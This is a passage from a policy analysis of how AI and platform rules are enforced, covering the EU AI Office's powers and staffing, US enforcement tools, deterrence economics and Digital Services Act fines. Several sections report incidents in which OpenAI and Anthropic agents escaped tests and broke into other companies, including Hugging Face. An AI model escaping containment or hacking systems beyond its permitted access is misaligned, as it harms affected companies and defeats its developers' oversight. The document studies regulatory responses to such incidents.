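By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

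Campaigners disagree about what the Commission should do with its powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups ask it to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market withdrawals and fines where necessary. They also point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, partly because it has so few staff.

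In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the Commission against devoting all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, and against choosing what to enforce based on headlines. Threats to fundamental rights are also systemic risks under the AI Act.

Both concerns are reasonable, and they are easier to reconcile because some of the Office's powers take much less work to use than others. A written question about discrimination takes the Office little time, so it can send one to every provider. An evaluation with full access to a model's weights takes scarce experts a long time, so the Office has to choose which providers to evaluate. It has more reason to choose a provider whose agents have already broken into other companies than one picked at random, but if it waits for incidents, it will learn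 little about harms that nobody notices.

### Does the Act reach models in testing?

The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. The agents escaped during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission has any power over what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of how far the Act extends.

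Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks that legislators never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that treating an escape as putting a system into service stretches the term. A company puts a system into service by supplying it for use, which OpenAI does not seem to have intended to do at Hugging Face.

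An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office will not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Critics sometimes attribute a broader claim to the Commission. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but it does not show that the Act grants it. There are better arguments in the Act's text, such as Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. If the exclusion covered everything during development, the word "development" would add little to that article. Scannell's side could reply that Article 55 means the further development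 of a model already on the market.

The exclusion also covers only the time before release, so it matters whether OpenAI or Anthropic already offered the models involved in the EU. A test is harder to describe as pre-market research if customers are already using the model. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU.

The Commission could also make a much weaker argument, that an agent's hack of a real company counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does not exclude. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

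The Commission probably has a stronger case on risk management than on the escape itself. It can ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain, secure and monitor their models, because both companies have models on the EU market and must manage their risks. Fining either company for what an unreleased model did in a test would be much harder to defend in court. OpenAI could also object that the Commission had no power to impose fines in July, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

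Legislators could settle the matter by extending the Act to a provider's internal use of its most capable models. This would matter for more than escapes, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Critics could fairly object that researchers need room to run risky tests to discover dangers. A rule that covered only containment and the reporting of escapes would not restrict most research.

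### What American enforcers can demand

American enforcers have mostly applied older, more general laws to AI. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases, agency records and the web up to May 2025 and identified 15 civil enforcement actions over alleged algorithmic discrimination. These include lawsuits by individuals and groups, cases brought by government agencies, and complaints asking an agency to act. The researchers could not find every case because court and agency records are scattered, so the 15 do not show how often enforcers succeed.

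The cases show that an agency with a legal right to evidence may still not get it. Federal agencies can issue subpoenas or civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over evidence before any lawsuit. Once a case reaches court, each side can demand documents from the other through discovery. But Chien and colleagues found that companies often give incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they kept poor records or because they are withholding something. Sometimes the people affected do not know that an algorithm assessed them.

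An investigator may also need a version of the software that no longer exists. The researchers call for methods to reconstruct old models from fragments of code and deployment logs, and to check a finding when only the system's inputs and outputs are available. A duty to keep each version and its logs would be simpler, if a legislature imposed it before the dispute began. The EU's documentation duties partly meet this need, which is one reason Article 91 may be more useful than a subpoena.

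Mandatory disclosure can also give investigators initial evidence. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to report data on their loans. The federal regulator of credit unions used two years of that data to study racial disparities in lending. When mortgage applicants sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023, alleging racial discrimination, they cited the regulator's research, so they had statistical evidence before the credit union had to hand over any documents. Job applicants rarely have anything comparable, because employers do not have to publish standardized data on how their software treats each group.

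The FTC is now using its general powers to ask about some of the same incidents as the AI Office. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents. If a company refuses such a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice.

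The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it does not have to settle whether a test counts as placing a model on the market. A company that promised customers secure testing and did not provide it could fall under that ban, whether or not it had released the model. But the ban does not define safe testing, so the FTC has to argue the point in each case.

Private lawsuits can also produce evidence. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's law against computer crime. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If a judge lets the case proceed, discovery could reveal internal records the company has not published.

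State laws on frontier AI give officials more specific information than the AI Act does, but less access. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. This gives the state an explicit right to some information about unreleased models, while the EU's lawyers are arguing over whether the AI Act gives a similar right.

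That right is narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent's hack of a company that hurts no one might not qualify unless it meets another of the law's definitions. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation and can use the state's general subpoena powers. But SB 53 gives officials no right to evaluate a model, so they can read a developer's risk assessment without being able to repeat the tests behind it.

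New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It also provides for an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department's experience could be useful, since it obtained the Apple Card lending data and had the skills to analyse them.

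## Staff, skills and money

The right to demand a lender's data is useful only if the authority has staff who can analyse the data. The number of staff it needs depends on how many companies the law covers, how often the authority checks them, and how long each check lasts.

### Estimating the workload

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

staff needed = companies covered × share reviewed each year × hours per review ÷ working hours per person

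Suppose a law covers 2,000 companies, and the authority reviews 10% of them each year by reading their documents, which takes 80 hours per company. One person has about 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings. The authority then needs 2,000 × 0.10 × 80 ÷ 1,500, or about 11 people. If it also tests the software of the companies it reviews, and each review then takes 300 hours in total, it needs 40 people. The figures here and in the table are illustrative.

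| What the authority does each year | Hours of work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents of 200 companies | 16,000 | 11 |
| Reads the documents of 150 companies and fully tests another 50 | 27,000 | 18 |
| Fully tests 200 companies | 60,000 | 40 |
| Reads the documents of all 2,000 companies | 160,000 | 107 |

If an authority with 11 people tested every company it reviewed, it could review only 55 a year, and the average company would wait 36 years for its turn.

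The wording of a law affects both how many hours each case takes and how many companies the law covers. Extending New York City's hiring law to all software that ranks applicants, for example, would make each case quicker but bring more employers under the law.

The formula leaves out complaints, guidance, court cases and management, so it gives a minimum. It also assumes that work arrives evenly through the year. An office with just enough staff for its routine reviews would have had to postpone those reviews when AI agents began breaking out of tests in summer 2026.

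Supervising the most advanced models involves far fewer companies but much longer reviews. Suppose there are 15 developers, and a thorough evaluation takes six people four months, or about 3,000 hours of work. One evaluation per developer per year would take 30 people. If every developer released three major models a year and the authority evaluated each one, it would need 90 people.

### How many people the AI Office has

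The AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates advanced models, has about 40 people. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the number at 36 in July 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that it was more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The sources may have counted on different dates or in different ways. Either number would be enough for the 15 imaginary evaluations above but would leave few people for other work.

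Virkkunen also said that the whole Office had more than 140 staff, but many of them don't enforce anything. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, and only "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" have names that suggest enforcement. The others include robotics, health and innovation policy. Comparing the whole staff with the number of companies to supervise would make the Office look better staffed for enforcement than it is.

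The EU AI Office has grown considerably. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on that work in 2025. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

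A staff of 160 could be too large or too small. At 3,000 hours per evaluation, 160 people could do 80 evaluations a year, which seems generous for 15 developers. But an evaluation that leads to formal proceedings could take much longer, and the same staff also have to examine copyright policies and training summaries from dozens of smaller providers. The Office will have a better idea of how many hours the work takes once it has taken several cases from the first question to a decision.

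### The 38 new posts

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect, the Associated Press reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The same number appears in the Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus (available from the Council of the EU). These are probably the same posts, and if so, the Commission did not create them to evaluate general-purpose models.

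The proposal's financial statement estimated that the Omnibus would create work for 53 full-time staff. They would supervise the AI systems that the Omnibus moved to the AI Office and set up an EU-level "sandbox", where companies can develop and test new systems under official supervision. The Office expected to find 15 of these staff internally and to need 38 more. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans to hire 53 people, but that figure includes the 15 existing staff.

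The Commission expected to spend €4.1 million on this in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. Staff costs make up about €5.8 million of the 2027 figure, or roughly €109,000 per person. At that rate, the 40 people who tested 200 companies in the earlier example would cost about €4.4 million a year. This is a small sum for the EU, and a leading AI company might spend as much on several senior researchers.

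### Why technical staff are hard to hire

Regulators may struggle to find suitable staff even when they have a budget for new posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described this problem in autumn 2025. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and informal pressure to balance nationalities narrowed the choice further.

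Senior posts took especially long to fill. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026, according to the European Commission, the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, to help it test and evaluate models.

The UK's AI Security Institute recruited much faster than the EU's AI Office. It started in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It could pay more than usual civil service salaries and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, while Transformer gives the AI Office's funding as €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the Institute in 2025, though the Office had recruited one of the Institute's researchers and a former Google employee.

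The comparison suggests that a government can attract technical staff without matching the companies' pay, but it does not show which of the Institute's advantages mattered most. Some scientists may also prefer the Institute because it does research and does not enforce a law. In an office that handles companies' secrets, a citizenship rule is easier to justify than a recruitment process that loses candidates because it takes months.

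Some enforcement tasks don't require a machine learning researcher. A caseworker can check whether a provider has published a training summary and whether it answers each question. A statistician can recalculate an employer's impact ratios. Specialists who have trained large models are mainly useful for evaluating such models and for recognising when a provider's technical answer is evasive. An authority that reserves them for this work needs fewer, but it still needs enough to continue the work when one resigns.

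Before August, the AI Office had no legal power to insist on access to AI models, and more staff would not have changed that. The Next Web reports that the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

### National authorities

Member states supervise most other AI systems, and many were late to decide who would do it. The AI Act requires each to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess products. The authorities must be impartial and have adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure.

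*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 21 of the 27 states had not submitted a law to implement the Act, and 13 had not announced any authorities. In March 2026, only eight states appeared on the Commission's list of contact points, as Marcelin reported. By 17 June, nine states had designated both types of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Germany, France and Spain were among the 12, so Italy was the only one of the EU's four largest economies that had finished.

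Germany suggested extending the deadline or, alternatively, having the Commission wait before taking legal action against states that had missed it. Ireland supported considering this suggestion further, in comments on the Omnibus that the Council of the EU (2026) collected early that year.

The authorities that enforce the EU AI Act are hard to count. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, lists 72 bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of which are market surveillance authorities. An article by the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, counts almost fifty times as many market surveillance authorities, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights.

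The difference probably comes from what each source counts. CMS includes authorities that already inspect products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, because those products may contain AI. Its examples include a recycling agency in Greece and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Cabas Arráiz looks for bodies with a dedicated role under the AI Act and seems to leave out many that cover a single sector, since Ireland alone has designated 15 market surveillance authorities. The figure of 2,000 shows how many bodies might one day deal with an AI product, but not how many employ someone who understands AI.

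Designation is also a poor measure of capacity. A government can name an existing telecoms regulator as its AI authority without giving it more staff. In August the European Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on states ensuring their authorities were "adequately resourced". Its Omnibus proposal had already noted that states were having trouble finding specialists.

### One authority or many

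Cyprus gave all its AI Act work to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided the work among existing regulators. In the Netherlands, draft legislation from April 2026 proposes ten sectoral authorities. About two-thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz examined have chosen to divide the work.

The main benefit of having separate sector regulators enforce AI rules is that they know their sectors. A banking supervisor already knows how lenders assess borrowers, has inspectors who visit banks, and can tell whether an AI system's errors would matter. A general AI authority would have to learn this for lending, medicine, transport and every other field. Sector regulators can also use their existing powers and contacts from the first day, and a failure at one does not stop the others.

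The main drawback of dividing supervision among many authorities is that it splits an already small amount of specialist work into even smaller amounts. Suppose a country has 600 companies to supervise, and its authorities review 10% of them a year at 80 hours each. That is enough work for about three full-time staff, or a fifth of a job at each of 15 authorities if they share it equally. Each authority then has to create a full post, give the work to somebody without the right skills, or leave it undone. If all 15 created a full post, the country would employ 15 people for work that three could do.

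Separate authorities can also interpret the same rule differently. An employer and a bank that both use software to sort applications might get opposite answers on whether a feature is lawful. Under the AI Act, if one authority takes measures against a system, the Commission or an authority in another state can object, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. This procedure helps settle conflicts, but it takes up staff time at several institutions.

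CMS argues that most of the 2,000 authorities could not understand an AI system's source code, even where the Act lets them demand it. This is plausible for an authority that mainly inspects packaging. But the lack of skills is a better reason to have a few specialists travel between authorities than to withdraw the power to demand source code from all of them.

A country can get many of the benefits of both approaches if sector regulators handle the cases and a central team runs the technical tests. The central team needs the right to see each regulator's evidence, and the regulators have to ask for help, which New York City's consumer agency failed to do.

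### What data protection law shows

The EU has much longer experience of dividing enforcement among national authorities in data protection, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Most countries have one data protection authority. When a company operates in several states, the authority in the country where it has its main EU office leads the case, and the others can object to its draft decision. Under this "one-stop shop" system, Ireland leads many of the cases against American technology companies because many of them have their main EU offices there.

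Ireland's authority took almost three years to fine Meta over its transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. It opened an inquiry in August 2020 and circulated a draft decision in July 2022. Other authorities objected, partly because the draft contained no fine. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit, settled the dispute, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023. Extra staff in Dublin would not have removed all the delay, because Meta's court challenge and the disagreement between authorities caused some of it.

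Christoph blames fragmentation for slow GDPR enforcement and notes critics' complaints that some authorities are inconsistent and lack resources. Fragmentation and a lack of resources make each other worse. When one country's authority leads most of the large cases, its staffing affects people across the EU, but only its own government can increase its budget. That government may be reluctant to pay for investigations of companies that employ thousands of its voters.

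New procedural rules for the GDPR, which will apply from April 2027, generally allow 15 months for a cross-border investigation and up to 12 more for the most complex ones. These deadlines should reduce the time that cases spend waiting for someone to work on them. But an authority that doesn't get more staff could meet a deadline by investigating less thoroughly, or by taking people off cases that have no deadline.

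The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models, which the Commission alone supervises, but not for most high-risk systems.

Some countries have given AI Act duties to their data protection authorities, while others have not. These authorities have experience with personal data and complaints, but the new duties can compete with the old ones. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told members of the European Parliament how his office was adjusting. As European Data Protection Supervisor, he monitors how EU institutions use personal data and now also AI. His office set up a separate AI Act unit by moving officers from other units and recruiting new ones, and it needed the Parliament's help with the budget for this. He did not yet know whether the office had the staff and technology to run a full sandbox, but a pilot project would help it find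 out.

Before its enforcement work fully began, the office also asked EU institutions to list AI systems that might be high-risk. Most of the systems were in employment or in areas such as policing and borders, so the office could direct its resources there. Such a survey takes little effort and makes the workload formula more accurate, because an authority that knows where the risky systems are can choose its 10% well. But the exercise was voluntary. The office also asked institutions to check for prohibited AI practices, and none reported any, which is only weak evidence that there were none.

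### Ways to do more with a small staff

**Supervisory fees.** Companies can pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Fee income grows with the market, and the arrangement is fair because the companies that create the work pay for it. However, because the cap is based on profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, and an AI developer can have hundreds of millions of users before it makes a profit. A fee per model or a share of revenue would avoid this.

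Fees must also withstand legal challenges. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. Companies might also gain influence over an authority that depends on their money, although this is less likely if the law fixes the fee and nobody can withhold it. Fee income cannot help an authority hire the people it needs if its pay scales or citizenship rules prevent it from doing so.

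**Shared experts.** The AI Office's Scientific Panel has 60 members, who also advise national authorities on request. If each member gave ten working days a year, their combined time would equal about three full-time staff. They are most useful for short, difficult questions, such as whether an evaluation is convincing or whether a risk deserves an official warning. National authorities may have to pay for the panel's advice, which could discourage the poorest from asking.

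An authority can also share experts internally. The US Federal Trade Commission created an Office of Technology in 2023 so that lawyers in its different departments could call on the same technologists.

**Contractors.** An authority can hire outside evaluators within weeks and stop paying them when a case ends. This suits occasional work, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Many of them also work for the companies that build those models. The authority still needs a staff member who can write the contract, notice a poor test and defend the result in court. Without one, it has to rely on the contractor's judgment, much as an auditor who accepts a platform's definitions relies on the platform.

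The budget for the Omnibus work includes five national experts on secondment to the Commission. They bring experience of national enforcement and take new skills home. But secondments don't increase the total number of specialists, and the authority that lends one may have no others. Secondments from AI companies would bring in rarer skills but would create obvious conflicts of interest.

**Automated checks.** Software can check whether a provider has published a training summary, or whether images from its generator carry a mark. Suppose the authority in the first example spent one hour per company on an automated check of all 2,000, then reviewed the 200 with the most worrying results. It would need about 12 people instead of 11, and every company would know it might be noticed. But companies may learn what the software looks for, as Meta's staff did with the Japanese regulators' searches,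 so some random reviews are worth keeping even if the automated check finds nothing wrong.

Of the five, automated checks and shared experts are probably the best value for enforcing routine duties, such as publishing a summary or an impact ratio. They help much less with the most advanced models, for which an authority mainly needs its own experienced staff. Faster hiring and more flexible pay therefore matter more to the AI Office than to a national authority that checks hiring software.

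### Is the real problem staff or will?

One objection is that authorities can always claim to have too few people when they want to avoid a confrontation. On this view, more staff would produce more guidance and meetings but not more enforcement.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews. The article reported that the European Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, and that they feared the economic and geopolitical costs if other countries did not follow. Worries about competitiveness had also slowed the AI Act's implementation. Voss, who had asked for many more staff in 2024, now also criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such rapid change.

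Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool. These dialogues could help a small team clear up misunderstandings efficiently, or they could be a way to put off a decision. The results should show which, since binding commitments would achieve much more than vague assurances.

There is also a fairly good case that staffing is the main constraint. Mätzler describes an office that was quick to request information, which does not suggest it was determined to do nothing. But sending a letter takes far less work than checking more than 30 replies, testing a model and defending a fine.

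The Commission's record on the Digital Services Act fits either explanation. It opened its first case, against X, about four months after the duties began to apply to the largest platforms. By early December 2026, the AI Office had also had its powers for four months but had not opened a case. Christoph points out that the Digital Services Act team had more people than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases.

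One way to tell a shortage of staff from a lack of will is to look at whether an authority does its easiest work. If it sends simple letters and asks for available help, but complicated cases pile up, it probably needs more people. If it leaves even the easy work undone, more people may not change much. By this test, the AI Office looks mainly short of staff. New York City's consumer agency cited limited resources, but under its previous leadership it left even easy options unused. Governments that had still not named an authority ten months after the deadline also lack will, since choosing an existing regulator requires only a decision and a short law.

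Staffing and the will to enforce also affect each other. A government that doesn't want enforcement can keep the budget small without saying so. The head of a small office has good reason to be cautious, because one long court case against a large company could occupy most of its lawyers. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the AI Office will have to staff them with people who are still working through the replies to its August letters.

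## Whether penalties make compliance worthwhile

A company that knows how few officials enforce a law may decide that obeying it isn't worth the cost. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of such decisions in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money complies if:

chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of complying

### How a $150,000 fine shrinks to $3,000

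Suppose a law requires employers to get an audit of their hiring software, and an authority can fine them up to $1,500 for each day they use the software without one. An employer that uses it for 100 days without an audit risks a fine of up to $150,000. Assuming an audit costs $30,000, an employer that considers only the money will buy one only if the chance of the full fine is above 20%. At a 2% chance, the expected fine is $3,000, a tenth of the audit's price.

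| Chance of a fine | Expected cost of a $150,000 fine | Fine at which a $30,000 audit breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 | $3,000,000 |
| 2% | $3,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| 20% | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | $75,000 | $60,000 |

The chance of a fine depends on every step of enforcement. If the authority notices 10% of violations and fines the employer in a fifth of those cases, the chance is 2%.

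In practice, raising fines is not interchangeable with imposing them more often, although in theory a tenfold increase in either deters equally well, and raising fines requires no extra inspectors. Many judges would consider $1.5 million disproportionate for a missing $30,000 audit, and a small employer could not pay it. Authorities also rarely impose the maximum. Even if a law allows fines of several percent of turnover, a company's lawyers will look at what the authority has actually imposed, and how often.

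Companies can also lower their risk by staying silent when nobody else knows whether the law covers them. Suppose an employer buys a careless audit for $10,000 and publishes it, and there is a 30% chance that an official reads it, finds the faults and imposes the full $150,000 penalty. The employer's expected cost is $55,000, compared with $30,000 for a proper audit and only $3,000 for publishing nothing. An authority that checks only published audits, as New York City's did with 32 companies, gives employers a financial reason not to publish. It could reduce this problem by treating honest mistakes leniently and looking harder for employers that publish nothing.

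### What the model leaves out

A fine is often only part of what a violation costs. If getting caught also led to $500,000 in legal claims and lost business, the employer in the example would risk $650,000, and the break-even chance of getting caught would fall from 20% to about 5%. At a 2% chance, skipping the audit would still be cheaper. But if a vendor would lose $40,000 in profit because a customer insists on an audit, buying one makes financial sense even if nobody enforces the law.

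Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, suggests that big platforms worry more about users learning how their services work than about fines, which have so far been fairly small. This is plausible, but that worry can lead companies to resist disclosure more strongly.

Many companies comply simply because the law tells them to, but most of the largest AI providers published their training summaries only when fines were close.

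Companies also rarely know how likely they are to be caught. A cautious employer may pay $30,000 to avoid a small risk of losing $150,000, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss. One well-publicised fine can make managers overestimate the risk for a while. But an employer that hears of no fines for three years will probably conclude that the risk is low. An authority with few inspectors can keep companies uncertain by choosing some targets at random and publicising the results.

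### Persuasion first, then sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement around the fact that companies have different motives. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argue that an authority should usually start with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the authority moves on to warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the authority eases off.

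Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Starting with punishment would antagonise companies willing to comply and take up staff time on problems that a conversation could solve. But persuasion alone would let a calculating company stall indefinitely, so the company has to believe that the authority can and will use the severe penalties at the top.

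The EU's AI Office also starts with persuasion, through "technical compliance dialogues". Wilson Sonsini reports that these may intensify now that the Office has enforcement powers, and that the Office may use those powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

In their open letter, The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to use the "full escalation ladder". According to Uuk, the signatories include two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The letter is compatible with the Office's approach, since both allow for talks followed by sanctions, but in practice they differ on how quickly to escalate beyond formal requests for information.

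The letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their computing power and evaluation results. Responsive regulation depends on such checks, because the Office cannot know whether to ease off or escalate unless it can tell whether a provider has fixed a fault or only says so.

The approach works best when an authority deals repeatedly with the same few companies, as the AI Office does with the leading developers. It works less well for hiring software, because officials never speak to most of the employers that use it. New York City's agency took an "education-first approach", but employers had little reason to expect tougher enforcement later.

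The Digital Services Act rewards cooperation by letting a platform avoid a fine if it offers commitments that the European Commission then makes binding. Peers describes this as in effect a settlement. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reports that in June 2025 the Commission accepted such commitments on some points but continued to pursue the marketplace over illegal products. The Commission later fined AliExpress over those products.

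Meta recently had a similar experience. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Three days later, it issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. An authority can therefore settle one problem with a company while escalating another. This gives the company a reason to cooperate where it can, but doesn't protect it from enforcement on other problems.

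### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, against X, and issued larger fines against Temu and AliExpress in 2026.

| Company | Fine | Failure | Case opened | Date of fine | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | Deceptive checkmarks, poor advertising archive, obstacles to researchers | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | Just under 24 months |
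| Temu | €200 million | Poor assessment of risks from illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | €550 million | Poor assessment and reduction of risks from illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 20 July 2026 | 28 months |

The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) divides X's fine into three parts. X owed €45 million for misleading users about who was behind an account through the way it sold "verified" checkmarks. Fabbri notes that X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Another €35 million was for an advertisement archive that users could barely search, where each report took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty. The last €40 million was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

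The Commission held X, two parent companies and Elon Musk jointly responsible for the fine. This matters for deterrence because the Commission calculates the legal maximum as 6% of the worldwide annual turnover of everything Musk ultimately controls. It called the fine a "relatively small proportion" of that turnover but still a sufficient deterrent.

It is hard to verify whether the fine exceeded what X gained from the violations. The Commission listed ways X might have profited, including subscriptions, extra advertising and fees from researchers, but did not estimate these gains when it calculated the fine. X had been in breach for at least 27 months, so the fine comes to about €4.4 million a month. If the violations earned X more than that, and there were no other costs, they would have been profitable even if X had been certain of the fine from the start.

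The Commission reduced the fine because the law was new and this was the first such decision. X had argued that vague duties and a lack of precedents should rule out any fine. The Commission replied that this would effectively delay the law. That reply is reasonable, since every new law lacks precedents at first. AliExpress's fine was more than four times as large, but its case was different, and the Commission's announcements don't explain the calculation in enough detail to compare the two fines.

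X has appealed. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases that X, its parent companies and Musk filed on 16 February 2026. In September the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court to let it support X, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). Until the court rules, X must pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee.

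The chance of detection is probably much higher for the largest platforms than for an employer with hiring software, because there are few such platforms and many people watch them. Delay is the greater weakness. The Commission sent AliExpress its first request for information in November 2023 and fined it 32 months later. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, points out that the December decision covered only part of the investigation of X. The part about illegal content and information manipulation was still open in January 2026.

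If the AI Office opened its first case in January 2027 and took as long as the Commission did with these three platforms, it would impose its first fine between August 2028 and May 2029.

Secrecy weakens deterrence too, because other companies learn little from a fine if they don't know the reasoning behind it. The Commission had not published its decision on X when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. Fabbri argues that outsiders could have reproduced most of the findings without confidential information, so the need to protect business secrets does not fully explain the secrecy.

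### What happened after the fines

The Commission also ordered the platforms to change. In its plan for its advertising archive and researchers' access, X promises better search, faster responses and free data for eligible researchers. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national authorities considered the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it in July anyway, after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit, so the Commission may not know whether the changes work until more than three years after it opened the case.

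Temu's first fine was for assessing its risks badly. The European Commission gave it until 28 August to submit a plan, according to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission backed the plan in October, Euronews reports in *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). But a company can describe a risk accurately and still do little about it. In November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was not doing enough to keep illegal products off its site. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, reports that Temu often failed to check sellers' safety reports, and that a trader whose shop was closed could still sell through others.

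The second finding does not prove that the first fine failed, because it is not final and concerns a different duty. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) adds that the May decision closed only one of four lines of investigation. Still, Temu could be fined twice over the same dangerous chargers and toys before the Commission knows whether shoppers are any safer.

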